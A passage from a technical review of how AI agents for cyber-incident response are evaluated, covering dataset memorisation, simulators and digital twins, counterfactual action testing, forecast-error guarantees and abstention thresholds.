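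These studies don't show that any of the 25 reference plans is wrong. Checking this would require comparing the plans for the CIC-IDS-2017 incidents with the corrected documentation, which should be quick because there are so few plans.

### Answers a model may already know

Another drawback of the public datasets is that language models have probably been trained on text about them. The metadata behind the reference plans is public, and thousands of papers discuss the CIC-IDS-2017 attacks. A model could recall which attack took place from the addresses in a log instead of working it out from the alerts. Hammar and colleagues also published their reference plans, so newer models may have been trained on those.

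*SALAD* is a derived dataset of 2,778,424 alerts built from two public intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, with ATT&CK labels, triage decisions and plain-language descriptions. It is useful for training, but it puts the old attacks into a form that a language model can easily memorise. It also spreads any labelling errors it inherits from the original datasets.

Prior knowledge of the public incidents probably helps the frontier models at least as much as the 14-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't obviously explain the smaller model's lead. But that knowledge may also have reached the smaller model indirectly, because Gemini and o3 wrote most of its fine-tuning data. If their own training data covered these incidents, some of the fictional incidents they wrote may closely resemble the real ones.

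Hammar and colleagues' agent can also look up the answer by searching a threat-intelligence service for addresses and vulnerability numbers from the logs. An attack from 2014 or 2017 has had years of write-ups, while a new one may have none. The lookup probably made little difference to the results, since removing it raised average recovery time only from 13.46 to 14.68.

One could test for memorisation by changing the addresses, host names and dates in the logs and running the agent again. If recovery takes longer even though the attack is the same, the agent was relying on memory. Attacks run after a model's training has ended would be a cleaner test, but researchers would have to run new attacks for every new model.

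### Better sources of labels

Researchers use synthetic and handmade labels because they have few alternatives. Organisations have good reasons to keep incident records secret, because the records reveal their weaknesses. Hammar and colleagues considered an evaluation in a security operations centre but left it for later, because the data would be sensitive and others couldn't repeat the experiment. Synthetic data can also cover attacks that a testbed can't run.

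The synthetic pairs clearly have some value as training data. Without fine-tuning, average recovery time on the 25 incidents rose from 13.46 to 25.68. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from matching the style of the reference plans, but style probably doesn't explain all of it. It makes sense to keep training on invented incidents while testing on labels from another source.

*The AInception Dataset*, from a European Defence Fund project, is one of several newer datasets that could help with the testing. It contains 15 simulations of three connected military scenarios: drones watching a border, an evacuation, and an attack on a military base. It includes Suricata alerts, logs from individual machines and attack timelines labelled with ATT&CK. Some simulations last up to six days, so they might provide the longer incidents that Gao and colleagues want. Response generation is one of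 the dataset's intended uses, but its list of contents includes no response plans, so somebody would still have to write them. Because the simulations are variants of only three scenarios, an evaluator should keep all variants of a scenario on the same side of the split.

*SecRespond* gives an agent a frozen copy of a compromised machine's disk and synthetic reports from security software. The agent must produce an analysis backed by evidence and a plan to repair the damage. An evaluator can check the analysis against the disk, but the disk doesn't react to the agent's actions, so it can't supply labels for state transitions.

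For those, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026) may be the most promising source. It contains event logs from a fictional company-style network where automated attackers and defenders were active at the same time. Repeated runs over two months varied the attackers' strategies, the simulated users and the network layout. Evaluators could take their labels from what happened after each defensive action, but they would first have to translate the logged events into the six recovery entries.

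## How can the effect of an untried action be checked?

In the ransomware incident, Snort raised a trojan alert when the infected server contacted the outside machine. The log can't show which alerts would have followed if someone had unplugged the server at that point, because nobody did. If $Y(a)$ stands for what happens after action $a$, the effect of unplugging instead of waiting is

$$Y(\text{unplug}) - Y(\text{wait}),$$

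and any single log contains at most one of the two terms.

Replaying the attack can't show the effect of an untried action. Hammar and colleagues obtained these alerts by running recorded packets through Snort, which raises the same alerts whatever the agent decides. Suppose the trojan alert recurs every ten minutes in the recording. An agent that unplugs the server and correctly forecasts that the alerts will stop would score lower than one that ignores its own action and forecasts more alerts. Replay is therefore suitable only for checking forecasts of what happens if nobody responds.

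Evaluators could delete the server's packets from the moment it is unplugged, which would remove the right alerts but couldn't add new ones. For example, if responders block only the address 222.88.205.195, the malware may try a backup address, and the recording has no packets from that attempt. Testing such a forecast requires a system that reacts to the response, or past cases in which defenders acted differently.

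| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | Which alerts a sensor raises if nobody responds | Anything that depends on the response |
| Simulator | What follows from its own rules, thousands of times over | Whether a real network follows those rules |
| Emulated network or digital twin | What real software and sensors do after a command | What the real attacker and users would do |
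| Log with active defenders | What followed the actions those defenders took | The effect of actions none of them took |
| Statistical estimate from logged decisions | An action's average effect, under certain conditions | Its effect in one particular incident |

### Simulators

CAGE-2, the standard simulation, is one of a series of public challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes its task as defending a small enterprise network against attackers written for that scenario. In the simulation, a researcher can return to the same state as often as needed and try a different action each time.

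However, the simulator's result may be wrong. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that some defensive actions in CAGE-2 don't work as intended. For instance, the program misidentifies one decoy (a fake service that lures attackers) as another. Some exploits fail on hosts where they should work, and some successful attacks don't appear in the defender's observations. To predict CAGE-2 perfectly, a forecaster would also have to predict the effects of these bugs.

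Emerson and colleagues also wrote a faster version of CAGE-2, MiniCAGE, and compared the two using six pairs of attackers and defenders. The correlation between the rewards was 1.00, which is good evidence that MiniCAGE copies CAGE-2, but not that either simulator matches a real network. CybORG, the underlying software, has an emulator that could provide that comparison, but *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) lists the emulator as closed source. CybORG also lacks some actions available to human defenders, according to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025).

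In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected the experience that 25 specialists shared at a workshop. They divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is how far the simulated network, users and attackers differ from real ones. The other is how the simulator translates events into the agent's observations, actions, time steps and rewards. They warn about "magic" observations that no real sensor could supply reliably, such as a flag that marks a host as compromised. The state forecasts discussed earlier have a similar problem, because the test always gives the model the correct previous state.

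### Emulated networks

An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers (isolated packages of software that share one operating system). A digital twin is an emulation that copies a particular network. In both, a real IDS raises the alerts, and commands can fail for ordinary technical reasons.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), who produced the ADS-24 data, ran 134 two-hour episodes on 37 virtual machines with an automated attacker called Lore. Each episode started from the same snapshot. The defenders could switch off a machine or block its traffic to other subnets.

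In the first version of the experiment, blocking a machine also stopped its alerts from reaching the monitoring system. A forecast that the alerts would stop would have been correct even if the attacker was still active on the machine. Some commands never ran because the alert system's queue was full, but the researchers assumed that every command had succeeded. Lore also malfunctioned for a while, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed this mistake only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing.

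An emulation therefore needs a separate record of the attacker's actions, a check that each response ran, and some runs without any response. Lore's log provides the record of the attacker's actions.

The ransomware incident would be harder to emulate. An isolated twin can't contact the attacker's machine, so the outbound connection would fail whichever action the agent chose. Evaluators would have to imitate that machine and guess how it reacts when a server disappears. The Windows XP servers would also need full virtual machines, because the container-based twins in these studies run Linux software.

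### From simulation to emulation to live networks

The same research group also tested its defenders in a simulator. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates attacks on a model of the 37-machine network. Two of the defenders learned by trial and error in this simulator, one with false and missed alerts and one without. A third follows a simple rule of acting against every machine with a suspicious alert.

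The table shows average scores from the two papers. Each score is the sum of penalties for compromised machines and disruptive responses, so numbers closer to zero are better. The emulation columns are for runs without simulated users. The "guided" attacker heads for a particular server, while the "exploratory" one chooses targets more randomly.

| Defender | Simulator, perfect alerts | Simulator, 1% false and missed alerts | Emulation, guided attacker | Emulation, exploratory attacker |
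|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 | −2,904 | −11,020 |
| Simple rule | −6,147 | −61,653 | −4,721 | −11,586 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | −6,501 | −62,453 | −6,307 | −12,422 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | −9,614 | −60,355 | −3,214 | −7,779 |

Doing nothing was by far the worst choice in the simulator, but the best against the guided attacker in the emulation. Someone who relied on the simulator would have deployed a defender that did more harm than the attack. The simulator was much better at ranking the three active defenders. With noisy alerts, it put them in the same order as both emulation columns, and the order stayed the same when simulated users were present. With perfect alerts, the defender trained on noisy alerts dropped from first to last of the three, while the other two kept their order.

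The attackers and episode lengths also differed, so this isn't a controlled test of the simulator. Nyberg and colleagues left a proper comparison of simulated and emulated alerts for future work because it would need an attacker that behaves the same way in both systems.

Results don't always transfer between simulators either. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an automated attacker that won 99.1% of episodes in its original simulator. In a second simulator, with hand-written rules to translate observations and actions, it won 47.4%. In a third, it won 0% with the hand-written rules alone and 100% over 20 episodes when a learned translation of the observations was added. A poor result in a new environment may therefore come from the translation rather than the agent's strategy. The study tested attackers, so its figures are only indirect evidence about defenders.

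The evidence on moving from simulation to emulation is encouraging but limited. *NASimEmu* (2023) reports that a simulator-trained attacker could break into machines and move through an emulated network of ten hosts, although unreliable connections made some actions fail. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) generates the simulator automatically from the emulated network, to avoid teaching agents actions that don't exist there. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, fits a simulator to measurements from a digital twin, trains the defender in the simulator, and tests it in the twin before deployment. Training in the simulator saves a lot of time, because an action that takes milliseconds there can take minutes in the twin.

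Hicks and colleagues cite a British defence programme that took the last step, to real equipment, by moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware. The move had some success but needed considerable engineering work. None of these studies tests a defender during a real attack on an organisation's live network.

### Estimates from logged decisions

With enough past incidents, one can sometimes estimate an action's effect without running it again. But a simple comparison can be badly misleading. In this invented example, responders unplug servers mainly when an attack is serious.

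| Incidents | Recovered within a day, server unplugged | Recovered within a day, server left connected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 serious | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 100 mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All 200 | 59 of 100 (59%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Unplugging helps in both kinds of incident but looks harmful overall. The standard correction is to give more weight to choices that were unlikely in their situation:

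$$\hat{V}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]}{\mu(a\mid x_i)}\,y_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is what the responders knew about incident $i$, $a_i$ is what they did, $y_i$ is 1 if the network recovered, and $\mu$ is the probability that they would choose action $a$ in that situation. The estimated recovery rate is $(40/0.8 + 19/0.2)/200 = 72.5\%$ for unplugging the server and $(6/0.2 + 72/0.8)/200 = 60\%$ for leaving it connected. The corrected estimate is that unplugging raises the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points.

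This works only if the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If it omits how serious each attack was, the remaining data won't reveal the error. The recorded actions must also have actually happened. Each action needs some chance of occurring in each kind of situation, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

The ADS-24 data meets the first condition unusually well. According to *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, the experiment's software shuffled the defenders between episodes, so the choice of defender didn't depend on how the attack was going. The midnight episodes are an exception because they always had the do-nothing defender. An analyst should leave them out or check that they resemble the other do-nothing runs. The dataset also flags the episodes in which blocking a machine silenced its alerts, or in which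 simulated users switched machines back on.

The second condition is more of a problem. Each defender always chooses the same action for the same input, so we can see alternative actions only by looking at the other defenders. When the first alert arrives, the rule-based defender acts and the do-nothing defender waits, so those two choices can be compared fairly, but the episodes diverge after that. The defenders also had only two commands, so the data can test forecasts about containment but not about copying disks, patching or restoring services.

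Checking long plans requires far more data. If a defender chose at random among four actions at every step, a particular sequence of five actions would appear about once in 1,024 episodes. Researchers could collect more useful logs by having defenders in an emulated network occasionally choose actions at random and recording the probability of each choice.

### A paired test in the twin

A direct way to test a forecast is to take a snapshot of the twin just after the trojan alert, run one candidate action, record what happens, restore the snapshot and repeat. Every action gets several runs because attackers, users and software don't behave the same way each time. Waiting should be one of the actions, and the model must make its forecasts before it sees any results.

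Suppose evaluators test each of three actions in 20 runs and check whether another trojan alert appears within half an hour. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Runs with another trojan alert | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 18 of 20 (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Block the outside address | 8 of 20 (0.4) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Unplug the server | 2 of 20 (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If $f$ is the observed frequency and $p$ the forecast, the average Brier penalty for an action is

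$$(p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The second term is the randomness that no forecast could remove. Over the three actions, forecast A's average penalty is 0.44 and forecast B's is 0.15, close to the minimum of 0.14. The two forecasts would have scored the same if the test had included only waiting.

The same runs can test state forecasts. After each run, evaluators would check the attacker's log and the machines to see whether the attack is contained, the evidence is intact and the service is working. They shouldn't infer containment from an absence of alerts, as the blocking problem in ADS-24 shows.

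Twenty runs of each action are enough to detect only large effects. For frequencies near one half, the difference between two actions has a standard error of 0.16, so a true difference of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.07. Nyberg and colleagues let their network settle for half an hour after each restore, so 60 half-hour tests would take 60 hours on one copy of the network, though several copies could run in parallel.

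Testing every possible plan is impractical, since three choices at each of five steps already give 243 sequences. It would be more sensible to take snapshots at a few important moments, such as before containment and before wiping a disk, and test single actions from each one.

### The August 2026 experiment

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues tested complete recoveries in a digital twin. Their testbed has one server for remote login, one for file sharing and three for web services. A gateway runs Snort and a firewall, and a separate client machine launches the attacks.

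In the first scenario, the attacker compromises three servers through a weak password, an open file share and Shellshock, a flaw that lets attackers run commands through a web service. In the second, the attacker also makes an unauthorised upload to a fourth server and scans more quietly. In the third, the attacker also takes over the last server by injecting commands into a diagnostic page, then uses it to probe the others.

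The agent first decides which server to repair next by simulating how the attack could spread. It estimates the probabilities for this simulation by repeatedly testing attack steps in the twin. It then proposes repair commands and runs them in the twin to see whether they work and how long they take. A command that can't run gets an infinite penalty, so the agent rejects it.

Gao and colleagues compared this agent with four frontier models and two earlier agents, with 50 runs for each scenario. One of the earlier agents was LLM-IR, the 2025 planning method by Hammar and colleagues. In the main comparison, every method received the new agent's order for repairing the servers.

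| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| New agent with twin checks | About 90% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | Below 75% |
| LLM-IR and IRCopilot | 50–65% |

The new agent's recovery time was also 15.1% shorter than the frontier models' on average. In a second comparison, each method chose its own order of repairs. The new agent again recovered in about 90% of cases, and its recovery time was 57.8% shorter than LLM-IR's and 53.9% shorter than IRCopilot's.

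With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 96% for a rate of 90%, and 60% to 84% for a rate of 74%. The agent's advantage over the best frontier model could therefore be modest in any one scenario, but it appears in all three. More runs would narrow these intervals but would not show how the agent handles a fourth attack.

The times include only the execution of the repair commands. They leave out planning, the language model's computing time and the checks in the twin, all of which an organisation under attack has to wait for. If a frontier model's commands took ten minutes, a 15.1% saving would be about a minute and a half. A single failed check could cancel that saving if it forced the agent to reset the twin.

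The larger problem is that the planner tests its commands in the same twin that Gao and colleagues use to score the result. To see how much this could help, suppose recovery takes six commands, each with an independent 90% chance of working. Without checks, all six work $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time. If the agent can test each command and replace it once if it fails, the chance per command rises to 99%, and the recovery rate to $0.99^6 \approx 94\%$. This increase is similar to the gap between the new agent and the two earlier ones, even though the planning hasn't improved.

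The results for the earlier agents support this explanation. Gao and colleagues treat these agents as versions of their method with some parts removed, and both did worse than the frontier models, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the high recovery rate. The recovery times have a similar bias, because the planner favours commands that ran quickly in the twin, and the evaluation then times them in the same twin.

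Still, the experiment ran the commands, which is stronger evidence than a grader's opinion of a written plan. A 14-billion-parameter model that could test its work in a twin recovered these servers more often than much larger models that could not. An organisation that can build an accurate twin during an incident would have this advantage. Hammar and colleagues had already proposed a twin as a source of feedback for their planner, but they describe the feedback in their experiments only as a written explanation of why an action is effective or not.

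The experiment can't show whether the small model plans better than the frontier models, or whether its commands would work outside the twin. If each command that passed had a 2% chance of failing on the real servers, six in a row would all work 89% of the time, and a 90% recovery rate would fall to about 80%.

A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of trial runs in the twin, then score the plans in a second twin that no method had used. The second twin should differ slightly, for example in its software versions and passwords, so that a command tailored to the first would fail. It should also include an attacker who stays active during the recovery, since Gao and colleagues don't describe one who reacts to the repairs.

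## Do more accurate forecasts give better plans?

Suppose the agent in the ransomware incident is choosing its first action. It could unplug the infected server and block the outside address, only block the address, or patch a vulnerability that the servers don't have. For each choice, the table shows the average number of actions a full recovery takes, counting the choice itself, and what two models predict. All the numbers are invented.

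| First action | True recovery time | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the server and block the address | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Only block the address | 6.4 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Patch a vulnerability that doesn't exist | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

Each of model A's predictions is off by two actions, while only one of model B's is off, by half an action. The planner takes the action with the lowest prediction, so it chooses correctly with model A and wrongly with model B, even though model A's average error is 12 times as large.

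A model can easily make errors like model A's, because every recovery must end by restoring services. If the model always predicts that this takes three actions instead of one, it adds two actions to every simulated recovery, and the ranking of candidate plans stays the same. To choose well, the planner needs correct differences between candidates, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

### A guarantee against useless actions

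In their 2025 paper, Hammar and colleagues prove that lookahead rejects useless actions if the forecasts are accurate enough. Let $J(s)$ be the true expected number of actions left from state $s$, and $\tilde{J}(s)$ the number that the model predicts. The symbols $\|J\|$ and $\|\tilde{J}\|$ stand for the largest values these take in any state. The forecast error $\eta$ is a number such that, for every state and every action,

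$$\sum_{s'} \left|\,p(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\,\right| \le \eta,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the next state and $P$ the true one. Finally, $\delta$ is the smallest amount by which a useful action shortens the expected time left. Proposition 1 applies if at least one candidate is useful and the agent runs enough simulations for their average to be reliable. The agent then chooses a useful action whenever

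$$\delta > 2\eta\,\|J\|\left(\|\tilde{J}\| + 1\right).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the time left equals one action plus the expected time left afterwards. In matrix form, $J = \mathbf{1} + FJ$ and $\tilde{J} = \mathbf{1} + \tilde{F}\tilde{J}$, where $F$ and $\tilde{F}$ hold the true and predicted probabilities of moving between unfinished states. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

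$$\tilde{J} - J = (I - \tilde{F})^{-1}(\tilde{F} - F)J.$$

The product $(\tilde{F}-F)J$, the error from one wrong forecast, is at most $\eta\|J\|$. The inverse matrix multiplies this by at most $\|\tilde{J}\|$, because the model can repeat the error at each step of the predicted recovery. Evaluating a candidate takes one more forecast, for the candidate's own effect, so its predicted time is wrong by at most $\Delta = \eta\|J\|(\|\tilde{J}\|+1)$. In the worst case, a useless action looks better than it is by $\Delta$ and a useful one looks worse by $\Delta$, so the useful action still ranks higher if its true advantage is more than $2\Delta$.

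The condition is very hard to meet. If a useful action saves one step and no recovery takes more than six, then $1 > 2\eta \times 6 \times 7$, so $\eta$ must be below 0.012. A model that gives the correct next state a probability of 0.98 has an $\eta$ of about 0.04, because its probability is 0.02 too low for the correct state and 0.02 too high for the other states combined. If recoveries take up to 12 steps, the limit falls to 0.003.

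The guarantee requires an $\eta$ below 0.012, which means that the model gives the correct state a probability above 0.994 every time. Such a model would make at most about 105 errors in 17,600 test transitions. Gao and colleagues' model made about 350, based on its published exact-match score of 0.98. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a planner that uses this model, unless most of those errors were mistakes in the labels or the outcomes were uncertain.

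A better average score would not guarantee a smaller $\eta$, because $\eta$ has to hold for every state and every action the model could write. A model that is certain and wrong about a single transition has an $\eta$ of 2, the maximum, whatever its average score. Hammar and colleagues suggest estimating $\eta$ by comparing forecasts with records of past incidents. This would reveal large errors on the transitions in those records, but it couldn't rule out large errors on other transitions.

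The planner can still work well when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the model gives the useless patch a 30% chance of hardening the system and a useful action a 90% chance of working, when the true figures are 0% and 100%. Then $\eta$ is 0.6, about 50 times the limit. But if each remaining stage takes one action, predicted recovery takes an average of 6.7 actions with the patch and 6.1 with the useful action, so a planner that compares these averages chooses correctly. With three simulations per action, as in the experiments, it would choose the patch about 5% of the time, if it breaks ties at random.

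The proposition's guarantee is also limited. It rules out useless actions but allows a mediocre one, such as blocking only the address in the opening example. It defines hallucinated actions as those that leave the expected time unchanged, so harmful actions don't count. The proof still works if the definition includes harmful actions, as it does in the February 2026 paper by Hammar and colleagues.

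### What planning and fine-tuning contribute

Hammar and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time, measured recovery on the 25 incidents, and found that lookahead helps.

| Version | Average recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.46 | 8.40% | 3.00% |
| Without planning | 20.87 | 15.91% | 7.75% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 20.48% | 12.64% |

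The gain from planning must come largely from forecasts that rank the three proposals better than chance, since choosing among them at random would be no better than taking the first. The forecasts also account for the small model's lead over the frontier models. Without planning, the fine-tuned model was slower than Gemini 2.5 (which averaged 16.21), DeepSeek-R1 (17.09) and o3 (17.28). The paper doesn't describe any lookahead for the frontier models. Testing them with lookahead would show whether the small model makes better forecasts or just has more chances to reconsider.

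The benefit of planning varied between datasets. Removing it added 3.1 units on the CTU data and 3.4 on CIC-IDS-2017, but 10.8 on the AIT data and 12.4 on CSLE-IDS-2024. The paper doesn't explain this variation, which could partly be chance because each dataset has around six incidents.

None of this shows that a *more accurate* forecast would improve the plan further. The experiment without planning compares having forecasts with having none. The experiment without fine-tuning changes both the forecasts and the proposed actions, since the same model produces them. To separate these effects, one could have the fine-tuned model propose actions while the original model simulates them, then swap the roles. One could also randomly flip 1%, 5% or 20% of the entries in the state forecasts and measure how much recovery time rises at each level. Both experiments would be simple to run with the published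 code and model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a planner doesn't need perfect knowledge of its environment. Hammar and colleagues compared their language-model planner with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, on CAGE-2 and another simulated intrusion. PPO trained for 10 to 20 minutes in the same simulation used to test it, so it could learn from the exact dynamics. The language-model planner had no such training but achieved similar recovery times. But PPO may not have made full use of the simulator, so this doesn't show how well a planner with perfect forecasts would do.

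### Why more candidates help less than expected

If each proposal has a probability $h$ of being useless, all $N$ proposals are useless with probability $h^N$. If the forecasts also filter out every useless action when there is a better one, the agent fails only when all $N$ proposals are useless. The failure rate should then fall exponentially as $N$ grows. Hammar and colleagues found a roughly linear decline instead. They conclude that the conditions of Proposition 1 probably don't hold completely, which they attribute to the small number of simulations.

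The measured rates stayed below the theoretical curve, but the curve includes a wide margin. It adds 0.28 to the estimate of $h$ to account, at 99% confidence, for the uncertainty of estimating it from 30 sampled actions. With so few samples, the shape of the measured decline is also uncertain.

Differences between incidents could also slow the decline. Suppose $h$ averages 0.3. Three proposals all fail 2.7% of the time if $h$ is 0.3 for every incident, but 6.3% of the time if it is 0.1 for half of the incidents and 0.5 for the rest. If every proposal fails on 30% of incidents and none fails on the others, the failure rate stays at 30% however many proposals the model makes. Neither better forecasts nor more simulations would then help, because the agent has no useful proposal to choose on the incidents where it fails.

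### A model that checks its own proposals

The agents described here use a language model to judge actions proposed by the same model or by another trained on the same data. This works when the model's mistakes are random, since it is unlikely to make the same one twice, but fails when they come from a false premise. For example, a model that misidentifies a server as running a vulnerable version of Samba may propose a patch for it and then predict that the patch will harden the server.

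The forecasts can also miss a problem that has no entry in the recovery state. In the August 2026 paper, Gao and colleagues had an AI coding agent check 150 generated actions, and it judged 128 to be as effective as the reference action. At that rate, if failures were independent, three proposals would all fail only 0.3% of the time, and a planner with perfect forecasts would complete six steps in 98% of cases. Yet the planner without digital-twin checks recovered only 50–65% of the time, despite a pooled F1 of 0.990 for state forecasts. The comparison is rough, because the coding agent judged descriptions while the testbed ran commands. A command with a wrong file path can look sensible, and a forecast of the six recovery entries won't show that it can't run.

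*STAIR* independently tests Hammar and colleagues' planner on 14 incidents in running networks, with ten runs each. The other baselines are SecLoop, an earlier system that scored only 0.04 on recovery, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, run with three language models.

| Agent | Recovery score | Attack suppression | Share of actions with verified progress | Steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
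| Hammar and colleagues' planner | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 12.4 |
| Claude Code, range for three models | 0.67–0.78 | 0.79–0.94 | 0.13–0.14 | 17.1–22.0 |
| STAIR | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 18.6 |

The planner's individual actions were about twice as likely to make progress as Claude Code's, but it recovered less and stopped earlier, possibly because it stops when it predicts that recovery is complete. A planner with slightly optimistic forecasts would rank actions well and still stop too soon. The test also put the planner at a disadvantage, because it received no feedback from the actions it ran and a separate language model had to translate its written actions into the available tools. Either problem could explain much of the low score.

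An independent check can catch errors that a model would repeat. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for kitchen tasks, checks a language model's plans against a hand-written world model that lists each action's preconditions and effects. A program executes each plan step by step and reports failures that the usual metrics miss, including latent ones that don't stop the plan immediately. Writing such rules for a company's network would take much longer than for a kitchen, but even a few would be useful, such as "a patch has no effect unless the vulnerable software is installed".

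Records of past actions are another independent source of information for planning. STAIR stores the measured effect of each action in its training incidents and retrieves the effects recorded in similar situations. Without these records, its recovery score fell from 0.91 to 0.79, and its rate of damage to legitimate services rose from 0 to 0.30. The records therefore seem to have helped the agent avoid harmful actions as well as find effective ones.

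### The lowest forecast is usually too low

Even if forecasts are right on average, the forecast for the action that looks best tends to be too optimistic. Suppose three actions all lead to recovery in six steps, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest estimate then averages $0.85\sigma$ below six. If single simulations vary with a standard deviation of one step, averaging three per action gives a $\sigma$ of 0.58, and the agent will underestimate the recovery time by about half a step on average. With ten candidate actions, the bias rises to $1.54\sigma$.

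A planner that picks the action with the fewest predicted steps tends to pick one whose steps were underestimated. If the actions are equally good, this only makes the plan look shorter than it is. If they aren't, the planner may choose actions with uncertain forecasts too often. Suppose a useful action takes six steps and the model predicts this exactly, while a useless one takes seven but its estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5. The useless action will look better 25% of the time. With two such actions, at least one will look better 44% of the time, and with nine, 93% of the time. Forecasts are probably least reliable for unfamiliar actions, so a planner may favour those. Considering more candidates also raises the chance of including a good one, so the best number of candidates depends on how noisy the forecasts are.

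A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. The agent's own choices then make the model's rare errors common. A test on randomly chosen transitions would miss this, because those transitions don't come from a planner looking for the lowest prediction.

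Simulating the winning candidate again and estimating its recovery time from only the new results removes the bias caused by random noise. With three candidates and three simulations each, this would take 12 simulations instead of nine. The extra simulations wouldn't correct an error the model makes every time.

The model needs real outcomes for that. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of proposed AI research experiments. The method runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their actual results to the records the model reads before its next predictions, so it collects data where overoptimism is most likely. The paper contrasts this with WMRL, a method that rescales predictions to fit real results but never changes their order. Such rescaling would correct model A in the opening example but wouldn't help model B, because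 the wrong action would still have the lowest predicted time.

### Consistency and abstention

Another response to unreliable forecasts is to let the agent decline to act. In the February 2026 paper, Hammar and colleagues use the spread of the predicted times $T_1, \dots, T_N$ as a warning sign. They compute

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T_i - \bar{T}\right)^2\right),$$

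where $\bar{T}$ is the average prediction and $\beta$ is 0.9. The value is 1 when all predictions agree and approaches 0 as they spread out. If it is above 0.9, the agent takes the action with the lowest prediction. Otherwise it abstains, gets feedback on that action from outside, and proposes new ones.

The idea comes from work on self-consistency, which found that language models are more reliable when their repeated answers agree. Those studies compared answers to the same question, whereas here the agent compares the effects of different actions, which may differ even when the forecasts are correct. In the opening example, perfect forecasts of 6.0, 6.4 and 7.0 give a $\lambda$ of 0.86, so the agent would abstain even though it had ranked all three actions correctly. If it instead made identical forecasts for three useless patches, $\lambda$ would be 1 and it would go ahead.

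With three candidates, the agent always abstains if its highest and lowest predictions differ by more than 0.84 steps, so it can act only when lookahead predicts little difference between the options. Hammar and colleagues give an example in which three effective actions have "similar estimates" of 10, 12 and 11. In that example $\lambda$ is 0.55, well below the threshold they use in their experiments, so the agent would abstain.

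They set the threshold using 100 sets of candidate actions in which the agent would have chosen a hallucinated one. To limit the risk to $\kappa = 0.05$, they need a threshold that at least 96 of the 100 sets do not exceed. According to their proposition, the agent then acts on a new set from the same distribution with probability at most 0.05. They describe this as an upper bound on the hallucination probability.

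But all the calibration sets contain a hallucinated choice, so the bound limits only how often the agent acts when its choice is hallucinated. An operator would want to know what fraction of the agent's actions are hallucinated, which also depends on how many good actions pass the check.

Suppose the agent's choice is useless in 200 of 1,000 cases and useful in 800. The bound allows the agent to act on 10 of the useless ones. If it also acts on 320 of the useful ones, 3% of its actions are useless. If the check is so strict that the agent acts on only 40 useful ones, 20% of its actions are useless. The proposition holds in both cases. It guarantees that at most 5% of single attempts end in a useless action, but the agent keeps trying until something passes. Its later attempts also include feedback, so they no longer come from the distribution used for calibration.

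The measured results are better than this criticism might suggest. With abstention, 2% of actions were hallucinated, compared with 6% without it, and average recovery time was 12.02. The agent asked for feedback an average of 2.24 times, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. However, the agent learns from this feedback whether its proposed action is effective, which helps it a lot. A comparison with an agent that asks for the same feedback at random moments would show how much of the improvement comes from the consistency check.

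### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next state, then use it to choose actions that earn a reward. The model isn't trained on that reward, so more accurate predictions don't guarantee a higher one. Researchers have studied this problem for years, and Lambert, Amos and colleagues named it in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

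One study trained 1,000 models for a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models with better predictions tended to earn higher rewards. On data that covered all possible situations, there was no clear relationship between prediction accuracy and reward. This matters for recovery forecasts because a broad test set contains many states that a sensible response would never pass through.

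Lambert and colleagues also attacked one model deliberately, changing only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward on the cart task without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score rose slightly. Because they searched for this failure, the result doesn't show how often it happens, but it does show that a high prediction score doesn't guarantee good control.

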